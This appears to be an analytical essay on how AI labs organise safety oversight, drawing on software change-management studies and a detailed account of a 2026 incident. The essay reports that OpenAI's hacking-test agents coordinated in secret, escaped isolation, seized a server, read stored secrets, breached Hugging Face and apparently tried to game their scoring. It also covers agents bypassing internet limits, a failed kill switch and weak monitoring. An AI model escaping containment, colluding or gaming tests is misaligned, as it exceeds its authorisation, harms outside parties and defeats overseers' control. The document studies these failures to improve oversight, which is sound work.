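Major changes are riskier to begin with, so these figures don't prove that the boards were useless. People from the firms blamed the complexity of major changes and the difficulty of splitting them up. Developers may also prepare more carefully when they know a board will review the change. But the FCA suspected that many boards were closer to "flight control" than to checking. An AI lab should worry about this too if its safety group has approved every model it has reviewed.

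Emergency changes, for which firms speed up some of the usual checks, caused new incidents only 1.5% of the time. Staff may not have logged a new incident when they already had one open for the same fault, so this is only tentative evidence for lighter checking. Firms that had kept the same governance arrangements for over a year had fewer incidents than firms with newer ones. If the same is true of AI labs, frequent reorganisation could be a risk whether it merges safety and development teams or separates them.

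Other surveys have found results broadly similar to DORA's. Forrester's *The New Change Management* found that sending every change to a board wasn't linked to fewer failures or better availability, although effective change management in general was strongly linked to availability. In Puppet and CircleCI's *2020 State of DevOps Report*, the firms with the most effective change management relied heavily on automated testing and much less on manual approval.

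Developers should still not approve their own work. DORA agrees that nobody should control a change from start to finish. It recommends that a colleague on the same team review each change while automated tests check for faults. It would also keep the advisory board, partly to weigh in on decisions such as whether reaching the market sooner is worth the risk. In an AI lab, one such decision is whether to release a model with an ambiguous biology score.

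### Who worked on the parts of Windows Vista that failed?

Microsoft's Windows Vista provides some of the most detailed evidence on how a company's structure affects its software. *The Influence of Organizational Structure on Software Quality* (Nagappan, Murphy and Basili, 2008) examined 3,404 Vista binaries, the compiled files that make up the system, built from more than 50 million lines of code.

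For each binary, they calculated eight measures of who had worked on it. These included how many engineers had edited the code, how many of those had since left Microsoft, and how many parts of the company had each made more than 10% of the edits. Another measure was the level of the lowest manager whose staff had made over 75% of the edits. Lower-level managers usually have smaller groups whose members work closely together.

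They used the eight measures to predict which binaries would be prone to failure in the first six months after release and compared the results with those of five conventional methods.

| Basis of the prediction | Share of flagged binaries that were failure-prone | Share of failure-prone binaries it flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Who worked on the code | 86.2% | 84.0% |
| How much the code had changed | 78.6% | 79.9% |
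| How complex the code was | 79.3% | 66.0% |
| How much it depended on other code | 74.4% | 69.9% |
| How much of it the tests covered | 83.8% | 54.4% |
| Bugs found before release | 73.8% | 62.9% |

The organisational measures did best on both counts. Who had worked on a binary predicted its failures better than how many bugs testers had already found in it. Nagappan and colleagues based the measures on the idea that engineers from different parts of a company are more likely to misunderstand one another, and the results are consistent with it.

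But predicting failures well doesn't establish what causes them. A difficult piece of code may attract engineers from all over the company and fail because it is difficult. One of the eight measures was the number of edits, which has little to do with the organisation chart. All the data also came from a single product.

The study is most relevant to the people who change an AI model. An alignment researcher and a developer who adjust the same training run should probably be in the same group. The study is much less relevant to evaluators, because its measures covered people who edited the code and left out those who only tested it.

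Working inside the development team doesn't guarantee much knowledge of the system either. On average, 31 engineers worked on each binary that Vista inherited from earlier versions of Windows, and only two of them had changed the same binary for Windows Server 2003. If an AI lab replaces much of its staff between models, its integrated testers could know little more about the latest model than an outsider would.

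### Security specialists in product teams

Software security is more like AI safety than general reliability is, because developers often see security as somebody else's concern. Some companies place a security specialist in each product team, or train one of the team's developers as a "security champion".

For a study by Tuladhar, Lende and colleagues (2021), a doctoral student in computer science spent eight months as an engineer at a software company, doing the same work as any new employee and taking notes. Developers accepted secure coding practices more readily when security experts belonged to the team and taught through the work at hand. Advice about the code a developer is working on is much easier to use than a general policy.

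The study covered one company, and the student's team made security products, so its developers were probably more receptive than most. It looked at whether developers adopted secure habits, and can't show how many attacks those habits prevented. It is reasonable evidence that specialists have more influence inside a team, but little evidence of whether they would oppose the team over a release date.

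### Why rare disasters are different

The failures in DORA's survey were events such as outages that the team had to repair or updates that it had to reverse. The best teams restored service in less than an hour, but nobody can reverse an attack.

Ordinary failures are also common enough to learn from. Suppose a software team makes 1,000 changes a year and 5% of them fail. If it drops outside approval and the rate rises to 8%, it will have 80 failures instead of 50, and will know within months that it made a mistake. Now suppose an AI lab releases ten models a year, and dropping an outside check raises the chance of disaster from 1% to 2% per release. The average would go from one disaster in ten years to one in five. The lab could easily go three years without a disaster and conclude that the check had been unnecessary.

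Delay can also be easier to justify at an AI lab than at a software company. Delaying each of ten models by a week costs the lab a lot of money, but could be worth it if the harm it might prevent is bad enough. A software company that delayed each of 1,000 small updates by a week would be crippled, and would prevent only failures it could have repaired in an afternoon.

A lab also can't easily copy the most successful habit of software teams, which is to release small changes often. A newly trained model arrives all at once, like the major changes that caused trouble at the British firms. The lab can let a few customers use it first, which helps with faults those customers are likely to run into, but less with dangers that appear only when a skilled attacker gets access.

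The software evidence therefore applies fairly well to routine AI work, such as adjusting a filter that blocks too many harmless questions. It offers little reason to drop outside approval for a new model with dangerous abilities. According to *Book thoughts and notes accelerate*, a reader's notes on the 2018 book, Forsgren and her co-authors found no link between delivery performance and requiring approval only for high-risk changes. A lab might therefore avoid most of the drawbacks of outside approval by reserving it for the most dangerous models. DORA similarly advises companies to flag high-risk changes early, because reviewers who treat every change alike have no time to think hard about the important ones.

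### Do integrated staff stop objecting?

People who work with developers every day probably come to share their goals to some extent, as critics of integration argue. Nagappan and colleagues expected fewer mistakes when one part of a company does most of the work on a binary, because its engineers share "a common culture, focus, and social cohesion". The same cohesion makes it harder to raise a problem that could ruin the launch, as some of Boeing's authorised representatives feared.

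Familiarity can also make people more willing to speak up. DORA found that teams whose members felt safe taking risks and being vulnerable in front of one another delivered software better. A tester might well find it easier to show an awkward result to a developer they know well than to an executive they barely know. But the survey measured software delivery performance, not whether someone would report a danger that could make the whole team miss its launch date.

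Separate reviewers can lose their scepticism too, as the British advisory boards that rejected nothing may have done. The bank study of separate risk managers is better evidence for the critics, but it did not compare those managers with a second reviewer from the sales side.

Much of this disagreement probably depends on who suffers from the fault. A developer whose update crashes a website may be woken at night to repair it, so they want the reviewer to find the problem first, and a reviewer who shares that goal will look hard. A developer whose AI model gives a stranger dangerous help may never learn of it, but will certainly hear about a late launch, so a reviewer who shares that developer's goals is a much weaker check. Labs can therefore integrate the tests for faults that would soon embarrass the developers, but should be more careful about integrating tests for dangers that would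 harm other people.

### How a deadline changes the comparison

The chance that a check works is the chance of finding a problem, times the chance that it is reported once found, times the chance that it is acted on once reported. The figures below are invented.

| Team and conditions | Find | Report | Act | Check works |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated, enough time | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.34 |
| Separate, enough time | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.27 |
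| Separate, too little time to investigate | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.16 |
| Integrated, some pressure to keep quiet | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.22 |
| Integrated, heavy pressure to keep quiet | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.11 |

With enough time, the integrated team does better because it finds more problems and can help fix them. The separate team reports nearly everything it finds, but this doesn't make up for what it misses.

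Suppose a deadline leaves the separate team too little time to learn how the developers trained the model, and its chance of finding a problem falls to 0.3. If the same deadline means the integrated team reports only 40% of the problems it finds, the integrated team is still more likely to find and report a problem (0.22 versus 0.16). If it reports only 20%, it is less likely to do so (0.11 versus 0.16). The two teams are equal when the integrated team reports about 29% of what it finds.

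The ranking therefore depends on which step the deadline harms most. If a lab's separate evaluators get four days with an unfamiliar model, its main worry should be that they will miss problems. Labs where the head of research decides the testers' promotions should worry most about whether problems get reported, and giving those testers another week may not help much.

A mixed arrangement could combine the integrated team's knowledge with the separate team's willingness to speak, but most of the benefit depends on whether the separate group gets the raw results. If the integrated testers still find 80% of problems, and a separate group sees every result, reports 90% of the problems, and has a 60% chance of getting action, lower than the integrated team's, the check works 43% of the time (0.8 × 0.9 × 0.6). If only half of the findings reach the separate group, the figure drops to 22%, no better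 than an integrated team under moderate pressure.

### Dividing the work

Woods argues that a safety organisation has to be independent enough to challenge senior managers and involved enough in daily work to know what is going on. It also has to be well informed and able to tell managers where to spend money on safety. These aims conflict because the people who know most about daily work are usually the least independent. Woods draws on the Columbia accident and on research into shared resources such as fisheries, which several overlapping authorities often manage better than one central command. Nobody has tested the argument in an AI lab, but it fits the evidence from software reasonably well.

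| Kind of work | Where to put it | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment research and choices about training data | Development team | The choices come early and are expensive to reverse |
| Filters and limits on access | Development team | They have to fit the product |
| Everyday automated tests | Development team, with results copied to the separate group | Developers can fix faults at once |
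| Danger thresholds | Separate group, with advice from developers | The people who want to launch shouldn't set the bar |
| Final tests for rare, severe harms | Separate group | Developers may never feel the cost of a miss |
| Ruling on whether the remaining risk is acceptable | Separate group | The launch date shouldn't decide the answer |

Work on the biology test would start months before the release. The separate group would set the score that triggers a trial with biologists, and one named member would book the biologists in advance. Testers inside the development team would then run the automated test on each checkpoint during training. Software would send every score to both groups at the same time, so no tester would have to decide whether to pass on bad news.

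If the score starts to rise six weeks before the launch, the developers can look for the cause while the biologists begin their three-week trial. The separate group then repeats the test on the repaired model and decides whether to release it. If a late change in training pushes the score over the threshold only ten days before the launch, there still isn't time for the full trial. But the separate group would already know the model and have biologists waiting, so it could delay the release or restrict access without spending a week finding out what had happened.

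Woods also recommends choosing the safety group's leaders outside the normal chain of command, funding the group independently and giving it money to spend on improvements. In an AI lab, that budget could include chips and a few engineers to lend to developers who need to strengthen a filter quickly. The group could then offer help as well as refusals. The engineers who work on the filter shouldn't later judge it.

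Testers inside the development team need some protection too. Someone outside the team could decide their pay and promotions, while the developers direct their daily work. Having two bosses would be awkward for the testers, but this arrangement would remove one reason to stay quiet about problems.

Having both groups takes a lot of extra work. If a lab spends 1,000 hours of expert time testing a model, and the separate group repeats the most important fifth of the work, that adds 200 hours, not counting the time the group needs to learn how the model was trained. The two groups will also argue about chips and whose result is right. The Vista study suggests that having more groups edit the same thing leads to more mistakes, which is a good reason for the separate group to test the model and leave the changes to the developers.

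A small lab may have too few specialists for two groups of evaluators. If only one of its six evaluators is a biologist, dividing them into two groups of three leaves one group unable to judge the biology results. The lab would probably do better to keep all six with the developers, let their head take disputes straight to the board, and pay outsiders to repeat the most dangerous tests. A large lab can staff two groups, but Woods warns that overlap between departments looks inefficient when money is tight, so the lab may not keep both. Managers who need to save time or chips before a launch will be tempted to cut the repeated tests first, since the integrated team has already run them once.

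## Why did warnings inside OpenAI not stop the Hugging Face breach?

In the seven weeks before OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, the company's staff noticed three times that something was wrong. They found the problem early enough to prevent the break-in, but either the news didn't reach the right people or the people it reached let the work go on.

OpenAI was measuring how well these agents, which use software tools on their own, could hack. It used a set of 898 exercises called ExploitGym and had switched off some safeguards to see the full extent of the models' abilities. The agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) counted about 1,200 agents that exchanged messages and about 700 that joined the attack on Hugging Face.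 The agents seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the test would score them so that they could cheat.

### Seven weeks of warnings

OpenAI published a detailed chronology in a technical report on 26 August. Around 26 May, while OpenAI was training new research models, an internal team saw an agent using a message board that agents had improvised on one of the company's servers. The team also saw agents reaching the internet without permission. OpenAI doesn't name the team or describe what the team did next.

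On 27 June a security tool raised an alert about a scan of OpenAI's research network. Responders traced the scan to an ExploitGym test and found that the agents were using a message board. The on-call staff advised that stopping the test was unnecessary.

Late on 4 July the agents' activity overloaded the server and it stopped working. The next day, responders found that agents had gained administrator control of it. They took the server offline, cancelled the agents' credentials and rebuilt it, but the leaders in charge of the response didn't realize that the agents had been working together. OpenAI restarted its hacking tests on 7 July. By the end of 8 July the agents had reached the internet again and set up a new message board.

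The agents broke into Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face announced a security incident on 16 July, and OpenAI contacted the company the next day, but only as a customer worried about its own data. After another alert on 19 July, OpenAI began stopping the tests. On 20 July it linked its agents to the break-in, and it told the public a day later.

| Date | What OpenAI's staff noticed | What failed | Time from the break-in |
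|---|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | Agents using a message board and reaching the internet | Reporting | 46 days before |
| 27 June | Agents scanning the network and using a message board | Acting, and probably reporting | 14 days before |
| 5 July | Agents in control of a server | Finding and acting, in part | 6 days before |
| 19 July | Unusual use of the server's credentials | Finding, because the alert came too late | 8 days after |

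### Where each warning got lost

The internal team's observation in May did not reach the leaders who handled the outage six weeks later. Acting on it in May would have caused relatively little disruption, because no one outside OpenAI was waiting for these research models. The delay left a security hole open while OpenAI was still training the model that later led the attack, and some of that training rewarded the model for getting around restrictions. OpenAI found that this behaviour became more common during one of the training runs, and thinks this may have contributed to what the model did in July.

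The decision on 27 June to let the test continue is the hardest to excuse. Two weeks before the breach, the staff had an alert, knew which test had caused it and had found the message board. OpenAI doesn't explain the decision. A critical essay, *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem*, says the company's report contains essentially none of its employees' reasoning, which would be most useful here. Plausibly, a network scan looked like part of the exercise because agents in a hacking test are supposed to hack. It's also unclear whether the on-call staff had the authority to stop the test. They "advised", and OpenAI has since promised clearer rules on who can stop a run, which suggests that the old rules were vague.

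The response on 5 July was good security work in many ways. The responders shut down the server, closed the hole and warned the company that makes the software. But they treated the problem as a faulty server, even though the agents would also look for the next fault. If someone had shown them the observations of 26 May and 27 June, they would have had a strong reason to keep the tests off until they understood the agents' behaviour.

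OpenAI accepts much of this. It wrote in the technical report that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a blog post OpenAI published the same day, uses "should" instead of "could" and lists weak escalation among the causes.

OpenAI may have missed earlier harm altogether. Hindustan Times' *How the Clash Between Money and Safety Created a Monumental Crisis* reports that in September a coalition of AI researchers said it had evidence that OpenAI's agents were behind an attack on a popular software service in May. If the coalition is right, OpenAI had more trouble detecting harm than its own chronology suggests.

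### Was schedule pressure a cause?

Neither the technical report nor the blog post gives schedule pressure as a cause. The best evidence for it is a New York Times article, *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security* (Frenkel, Volz and Freedman, 2026). The article reported that two employees had emailed top executives months before the breach because they were worried that OpenAI wasn't monitoring its newest models properly during tests. The employees said that the executives told them the tests had to move as quickly as possible so that the models could come out on time, and that OpenAI added no new security measures.

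If their account is right, this warning got further than the other three. The employees had found a problem and told people who could fix it, but those people decided not to because of the release date. The problem also mattered in July, when OpenAI already had automated monitors that read a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour but wasn't running them on the ExploitGym tests.

The Times saw the emails, but the employees are anonymous, and the emails may have been about other tests. The model that carried out most of the attack was a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release, so it had no launch date to meet. GPT-5.6 Sol also took part, and OpenAI released GPT-5.6 the same week it restarted the tests. Restarting a day after rebuilding the server looks hurried, but there is no public evidence that a deadline influenced that decision or the one on 27 June. The pressure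 may have been more general. OpenAI and Anthropic were racing each other to go public, and staff in such a company can feel pressure to keep working even without a specific deadline.

### Can the merger explain the breach?

The new reporting line from the merger of OpenAI's safety and research teams almost certainly wasn't in force for the first two warnings. Wired reported the merger on 10 July, the day before the attack on Hugging Face started. The internal team saw the agents misbehaving more than six weeks before Wired's report, and the on-call staff made their decision 13 days before it. The responders dealt with the outage on 5 July. The new reporting line could just about have been in force by then, since it may have started a few days before Wired's report.

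The merger also probably did not involve the people who handled the alerts. A cybersecurity tool raised the alerts of 27 June and 19 July, and the staff who answered them probably worked in security. Employees told the Times that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and Dane Stuckey, its chief information security officer, made many of the daily decisions about security. Neither job was part of the merger as Wired described it. OpenAI's chronology also shows no alerts between 8 and 13 July, when the reorganisation might have distracted staff.

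This doesn't show that integrated safety teams work well. OpenAI had reportedly put its safety organisation under a research lead once before, so the teams may already have been integrated in May. If so, the breach happened under an earlier integrated arrangement.

The episode also supports closer integration. In May one part of the company knew something that another part needed, and OpenAI's research chief gave this kind of coordination problem as the reason for the merger. But the incident responders needed the news most, and putting safety staff under a research executive wouldn't by itself have connected those staff to security. According to Frenkel and colleagues, Google, Meta and Anthropic have also disclosed that their models escaped from tests and attacked other systems, so one company's organisational structure is unlikely to be the cause.

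### What METR and Redwood Research could check

Wijk and Cotra work for METR, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, a group that studies how to keep AI under control. They spent six days at OpenAI and read transcripts of the agents' actions and reasoning. Their report is the best independent account of the agents, but it can't establish who at OpenAI knew what. Their remit excluded the company's own investigation, its plans to fix the problems, and the incidents during training. OpenAI set the period they could examine, which began on 26 June, a month after the first warning. They also didn't see OpenAI's report before it came out. Information about the missed warnings therefore comes only from OpenAI and from employees who spoke to reporters.

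Their work does show how hard it is for people to spot such trouble by reading. The agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files in about five days, and the investigators had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable. In a separate pilot review, METR and Redwood found gaps in OpenAI's monitoring as it stood on 21 July, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. OpenAI said it had fixed the gaps that affected its products' safeguards, but the reviewers hadn't verified the fixes.

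### Is OpenAI's safety work reactive?

David Robinson, who wrote OpenAI's launch safety reports until he resigned, criticised both the sprint between launches and the company's basic approach to safety. In an essay in The Atlantic, he argued that OpenAI works by trial and error, looking for problems and then improving its safeguards, and that this "guarantees periodic failures" (quoted in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'*, 2026). The failures grow as the models become more capable. OpenAI replied that it continues to improve its safety measures, but that doesn't really answer Robinson, who agrees that it improves them after each failure.

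mk.ru's *Руководитель службы безопасности ушел из-за проблем с ИИ* (2026), citing the Guardian, reports that Robinson considered the Hugging Face attack typical of an industry where people work quickly and flexibly. He wants AI labs to work more like nuclear power plants or busy airports, with several layers of protection and slow, careful planning, so that one person's mistake can't cause a disaster. On 27 June, the test kept running because the on-call staff made one mistaken judgement.

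The chronology mostly supports his description, "reactive". The agents had already hacked another company when OpenAI extended its monitors to tests like ExploitGym, tightened the agents' isolation and wrote clearer rules for stopping work. But OpenAI had built the monitors before the breach and used them on many of its training runs, and it had other methods in development. It had much of what it needed but hadn't applied it to the riskiest tests, even though two employees had reportedly asked for better monitoring. OpenAI failed to act on a warning as much as it failed to plan ahead.

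Robinson isn't a typical AI doomsayer. In *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, thezvi describes Robinson's worries as fairly ordinary and notes that Robinson was the lead writer of the safety report on GPT-6 Astra. He probably knew much more about the rush before a launch than about the on-call staff's work, so his essay is stronger evidence about OpenAI's culture than about any particular decision in June.

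### Would the new rules have caught the old warnings?

OpenAI's main change was its August rule on alerts. It aims to notify staff within 30 minutes, and they should pause the work if they can't show within another 30 that a severe alert is false. Responders can end an experiment themselves, but the pause depends on somebody responding. In August, OpenAI was still building a system to shut down a test automatically when nobody answers.

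The new rule would probably have changed the outcome on 27 June. The responders investigated and found that the agents were misusing the network, so they couldn't have called it a false alarm. Under the old practice, the test continued unless someone made the case for stopping it, much as Thiokol's engineers had to prove that Challenger wasn't ready to fly. Under the new rule, the test stops unless someone makes the case for continuing, provided that somebody classes the alert as severe.

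On 19 July the first alert came at 12:03 (UTC), and responders began stopping the tests at 17:37. In between, the agents read 956 of OpenAI's stored secrets, including credentials for its monitoring tool. If the alert had counted as severe and staff had met both time limits, the tests would have stopped by 13:03, an hour and 40 minutes before the agents reached the secrets.

The rule would have helped much less in May, when people noticed the problem without an alarm. OpenAI is writing a separate procedure for passing on what employees notice, and this may matter more than better monitors. The company estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face, but the internal team had seen the behaviour 46 days before.

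Rules like this also tend to weaken over time. If 19 out of 20 severe alerts are harmless, researchers who lose a day's work each time will press for a narrower definition of "severe", and tired responders will find reasons to call an alert false more quickly. Shutting down an agent can also fail for technical reasons. According to Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken*, Robinson cites a more recent incident in which a "kill switch" didn't stop an OpenAI agent.

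OpenAI wants safety cases before it continues frontier training runs. These would make the burden of proof explicit, since a run without a good argument for its safety shouldn't go ahead. But according to Korbak, Wang and Balesni in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, one of the three safety researchers OpenAI later fired had co-led the safety-case programme.

### Can the merged safety function say no?

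Since the breach, OpenAI has stopped or delayed its work several times. On 25 July it halted all training and use of the model that had led the attack. The same day, Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has already blown past its own internal red lines* (2026) reported that experts thought OpenAI's policy may already have required a pause in development. On 18 August OpenAI announced that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the models it meant to release. It kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026).

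Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) attributes the August pauses both to the breach and to OpenAI's finding that Astra might have reached a critical level of hacking ability. That finding came from tests before release, so in this case a warning did lead to action before the model had done any known harm. But the chief executive, Sam Altman, also wanted to slow down, and told the journalist Alex Heath that OpenAI's unreleased models showed "various degrees of misalignment", according to thezvi. Because he agreed with the safety team, this case doesn't show that the team can stop him when he disagrees.

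OpenAI paused again in September. On the 20th, an agent in a training run got around internet restrictions and contacted an outside chatbot, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (September 2026). OpenAI stopped that run, then paused other work in which its most capable models used tools. The Associated Press linked the wider pause to agents that had probed US government websites over the summer. Agents had broken the rules again despite the August changes, but OpenAI reacted within days instead of weeks.

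OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra is the best evidence that its merged safety function can stop a release. Researchers raised concerns during internal tests, those concerns reached people who could act on them, and OpenAI cancelled the planned October release before any customer had used the model. That meets all three conditions for an effective check. The decision also had a downside for OpenAI, which didn't release the next version, GPT-6.2, until 17 November.

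GPT-6.1 failed to stay within its authorisation, the same kind of fault that had put OpenAI on front pages in July, and prosecutors, politicians and reporters were watching for a repeat. A company that always listens to its safety staff would probably have held the model back, but so would one that listens only when the public is watching. If the first had a 90% chance of doing so and the second 80%, someone who thought the two equally likely before OpenAI held the model back should now put the chance that OpenAI is the first kind at about 53%.

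Better evidence would come from an objection about a danger that hasn't yet embarrassed anyone, such as the ambiguous biology score ten days before a launch. It would be stronger still if a rival had just released a model and people no longer had the summer of 2026 in mind. OpenAI's record before the breach isn't encouraging, because the executives who received the two employees' emails reportedly chose the release date. But the new rules didn't exist then, and people who went through that summer may judge the next warning differently.

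Anthropic's behaviour suggests that the public failure mattered more than the reporting line. On 30 July, nine days after OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic revealed that its models had broken into three organisations during badly configured tests going back to April (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, July 2026). Anthropic then halted outside hacking evaluations and paused its riskier reinforcement learning environments for several weeks (Anthropic, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, August 2026). Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer has more power over releases than OpenAI's safety group, but both companies paused after their models had attacked outsiders.

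## Can boards, auditors and outside assessors supply the independence?

OpenAI's chief executive agreed with slowing down after July 2026, so the pauses don't show who could have stopped him if he had disagreed. In principle a lab's board could stop its chief executive, and auditors or outside assessors could at least expose a bad decision. OpenAI's board has the formal power but relies on managers for much of what it knows. Outside assessors can check for themselves, but the labs choose them and still make the release decisions. Internal audit could fill part of the gap, though few AI labs have committed to it.

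### OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee

The committee belongs to the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the charity that controls the company, and oversees safety and security across OpenAI. Its chair is Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University. Paul Christiano, who led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021, has joined the committee. He also advises the US government's centre for evaluating AI models, where he will not take part in model evaluations or anything involving OpenAI. Unlike many company directors, both men could read a biology evaluation and ask awkward questions about it.

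According to OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024), the committee spent 90 days reviewing the company's safety processes and recommended independent oversight. Altman, who had been a member, left the committee. The committee also reviewed the safety assessment of the o1 model, and OpenAI said the committee could delay a release until the company had dealt with its concerns.

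According to the same post, the company's leaders would brief the committee on the safety evaluations for major releases. This is the arrangement's weak point, because in the ten-day case the committee would probably hear about the biology result from people who work for the chief executive. They might sincerely describe it as an ambiguous score with a fix already in place. The head of the NASA centre responsible for Challenger's boosters heard about the O-rings in much the same way.

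A committee can meet by video within hours, so its speed depends mostly on how soon somebody tells it about a disagreement. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework doesn't commit OpenAI to telling the committee before a disputed release. It would help to have a simple rule that the Safety Advisory Group sends its recommendation and the raw results straight to the committee whenever it disagrees with the chief executive.

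Managers can't simply dismiss directors, but directors can still lose their seats after a fight with management. OpenAI's board fired Altman in November 2023. Most of the staff threatened to leave, he was back within five days, and three of the four directors who had voted him out left the board. A director who blocks a big release would have a stronger case if safety staff had put their objections in writing.

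The Foundation also owns a large stake in the company, so a delay that lowers the company's value leaves the Foundation with less to give away. Bret Taylor chairs the boards of both the Foundation and the company. Christiano can attend the company board's meetings but can't vote.

Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group, argues that the Foundation is accountable for the Hugging Face breach. The group says the commitments that state attorneys general obtained from OpenAI when it restructured in 2025 cover the kinds of decision that led to the breach, such as how to supervise an untested model and how soon to resume work after a partial repair. It describes safety as the one narrow area where the nonprofit kept total control. If that's right, the committee can't treat the on-call staff's mistake in June as purely a management matter.

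### What internal auditors would look at

Internal auditors, who report to the board, can spend weeks on a question that a part-time director reads about over a weekend. Schuett argues that a lab's auditors could identify risk controls that don't work, give the board a more accurate picture of the danger and take reports from whistleblowers. He cites studies from other industries that link internal audit with stronger controls and better fraud prevention. But well-run companies may be more willing to pay for good auditors, which could explain part of the link.

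He also admits that audits have serious limits. They add friction, and senior managers can capture the auditors, for instance if the head of audit hopes for a management job next. An audit is also only as good as the people who do it. Someone who has spent a career on financial controls may see nothing odd about a biology test that was run on an early version of a model.

In *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) work out what such a team might do. They compare audits of the model, of the technical systems around it and of how the company makes decisions.

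| What auditors examine | Example | How fast the findings go out of date | Cost | Disruption to releases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model | Whether a filter reliably blocks dangerous requests | Fast | High | High |
| Systems around it | Access controls, monitoring and incident response | Moderately fast | Medium | Medium |
| Governance | Who can hold a release, and how warnings reach the board | Slowly | Low | Low |

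The ratings are judgements rather than measurements, but they seem about right. A new way of tricking a model can invalidate last month's test of a filter, while the list of people who may stop a release rarely changes. Outside groups already test models, but Gomez and colleagues found little evidence that anyone checks whether labs' wider controls work or whether labs follow their own safety frameworks.

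Some of these checks need very little AI expertise. OpenAI had automated monitors before the breach but wasn't running them on the ExploitGym hacking tests. An auditor could have found this gap in an afternoon by comparing a list of the riskiest tests with a list of what the monitors covered.

Gomez and colleagues favour a mixed team, in which an internal head of audit brings in outside specialists. Employees keep secrets inside the company, while outsiders have less reason to please it. Each specialist's access to sensitive material can also vary with what they need.

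What auditors can conclude depends heavily on their access. They could establish from organisation charts and written procedures that OpenAI has a Safety Advisory Group that receives reports. They would need interviews and incident records to learn whether the reports arrive in time, and test results and logs to learn whether the reports are accurate. Each increase in access raises the risk of a leak. Gomez and colleagues suggest limiting how long auditors have access, or having them read the most sensitive material in a controlled environment.

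### Can audits keep up with releases?

Auditors cannot supply the independence if they try to examine every model. Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate of one major release about every 110 days, so an annual audit would happen once every three releases. At Anthropic's pace in the late summer of 2026, one release every 30 days, it would happen once every 12. At that pace, even a quick six-week audit of one model would finish after the next model was out.

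Audits of decisions can keep up much better. Suppose that every three months the auditors compare the testers' raw results for the last three releases with what the chief executive received. In one case, they find that a clear warning had become a footnote. The finding comes too late for that model, but the board learns of the problem before the next three releases.

In the ten-day case, internal auditors would be most useful months earlier, when they could check whether anyone had reserved the biologists, whether the tester knew whom to call and whether that person could really hold the release. They would have little to add during the ten days unless the lab also used continuous auditing, one of the options Gomez and colleagues discuss. In a simple version, software would alert the board whenever a launch has a date but a required test has no result.

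Auditors would be less independent if they also approved each release, because they would then be auditing their own decisions and would have a launch date to meet like everyone else.

### What outside assessors were promised and what they got

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to put independent evaluators inside his company, and Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same, with "employee-like access". Ten days later OpenAI published principles for assessors. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reported that these included time for the company to fix problems before assessors publish them. That delay is sensible for a security hole that an attacker could use, but if assessors find that executives ignored a warning, it mainly gives the company time to prepare its answer.

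Both companies then bargained over the details. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, a Reuters report, says both had sought significant control over what assessors could publish because they feared leaks of trade secrets. Anthropic became more flexible as the talks went on. It announced its terms with METR on 15 October, and OpenAI announced agreements with four groups on 16 November. Of the four, Apollo Research has published some of the most detailed terms.

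| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people | Six people, for four months |
| Talking to staff | Staff should share information, apart from some excluded subjects | Approved staff only, unless OpenAI is brought in |
| Internal messages | Access to internal systems roughly equal to that of Anthropic's own risk assessors | No access to Slack |
| Scope | Risks, incidents and company practices | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would notice |
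| What the company can withhold | Customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture | Material whose release would be infeasible, insecure or a threat to its intellectual property |
| Publishing | No veto for Anthropic, which can require narrow redactions | Two reports, from which OpenAI may ask to remove confidential information |

METR's terms with Anthropic are much better than Apollo's with OpenAI. METR can investigate Anthropic's behaviour as well as its models', and it can publicly dispute a redaction. Apollo can explain how redactions affect its conclusions, and OpenAI can't ask for a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable. But if an employee tells Apollo something important, Apollo can publish it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it some other way. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can report the refusal.

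The other OpenAI agreements are narrower. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by thezvi, reports that METR will start with a single training run, OpenAI's largest of its kind, though it can set its own priorities within that run. OpenAI acknowledges that METR proposed a broader arrangement. Transluce gets six weeks to examine OpenAI's alignment tests and can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) adds that in many cases OpenAI approves each member of the assessors' teams.

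thezvi points out that none of the four will check whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments. Transluce and OpenAI, however, intend to follow up in early 2027 with about eight weeks of work that would cover how test results affect release decisions. This is the closest any of the agreements comes to addressing the ten-day case.

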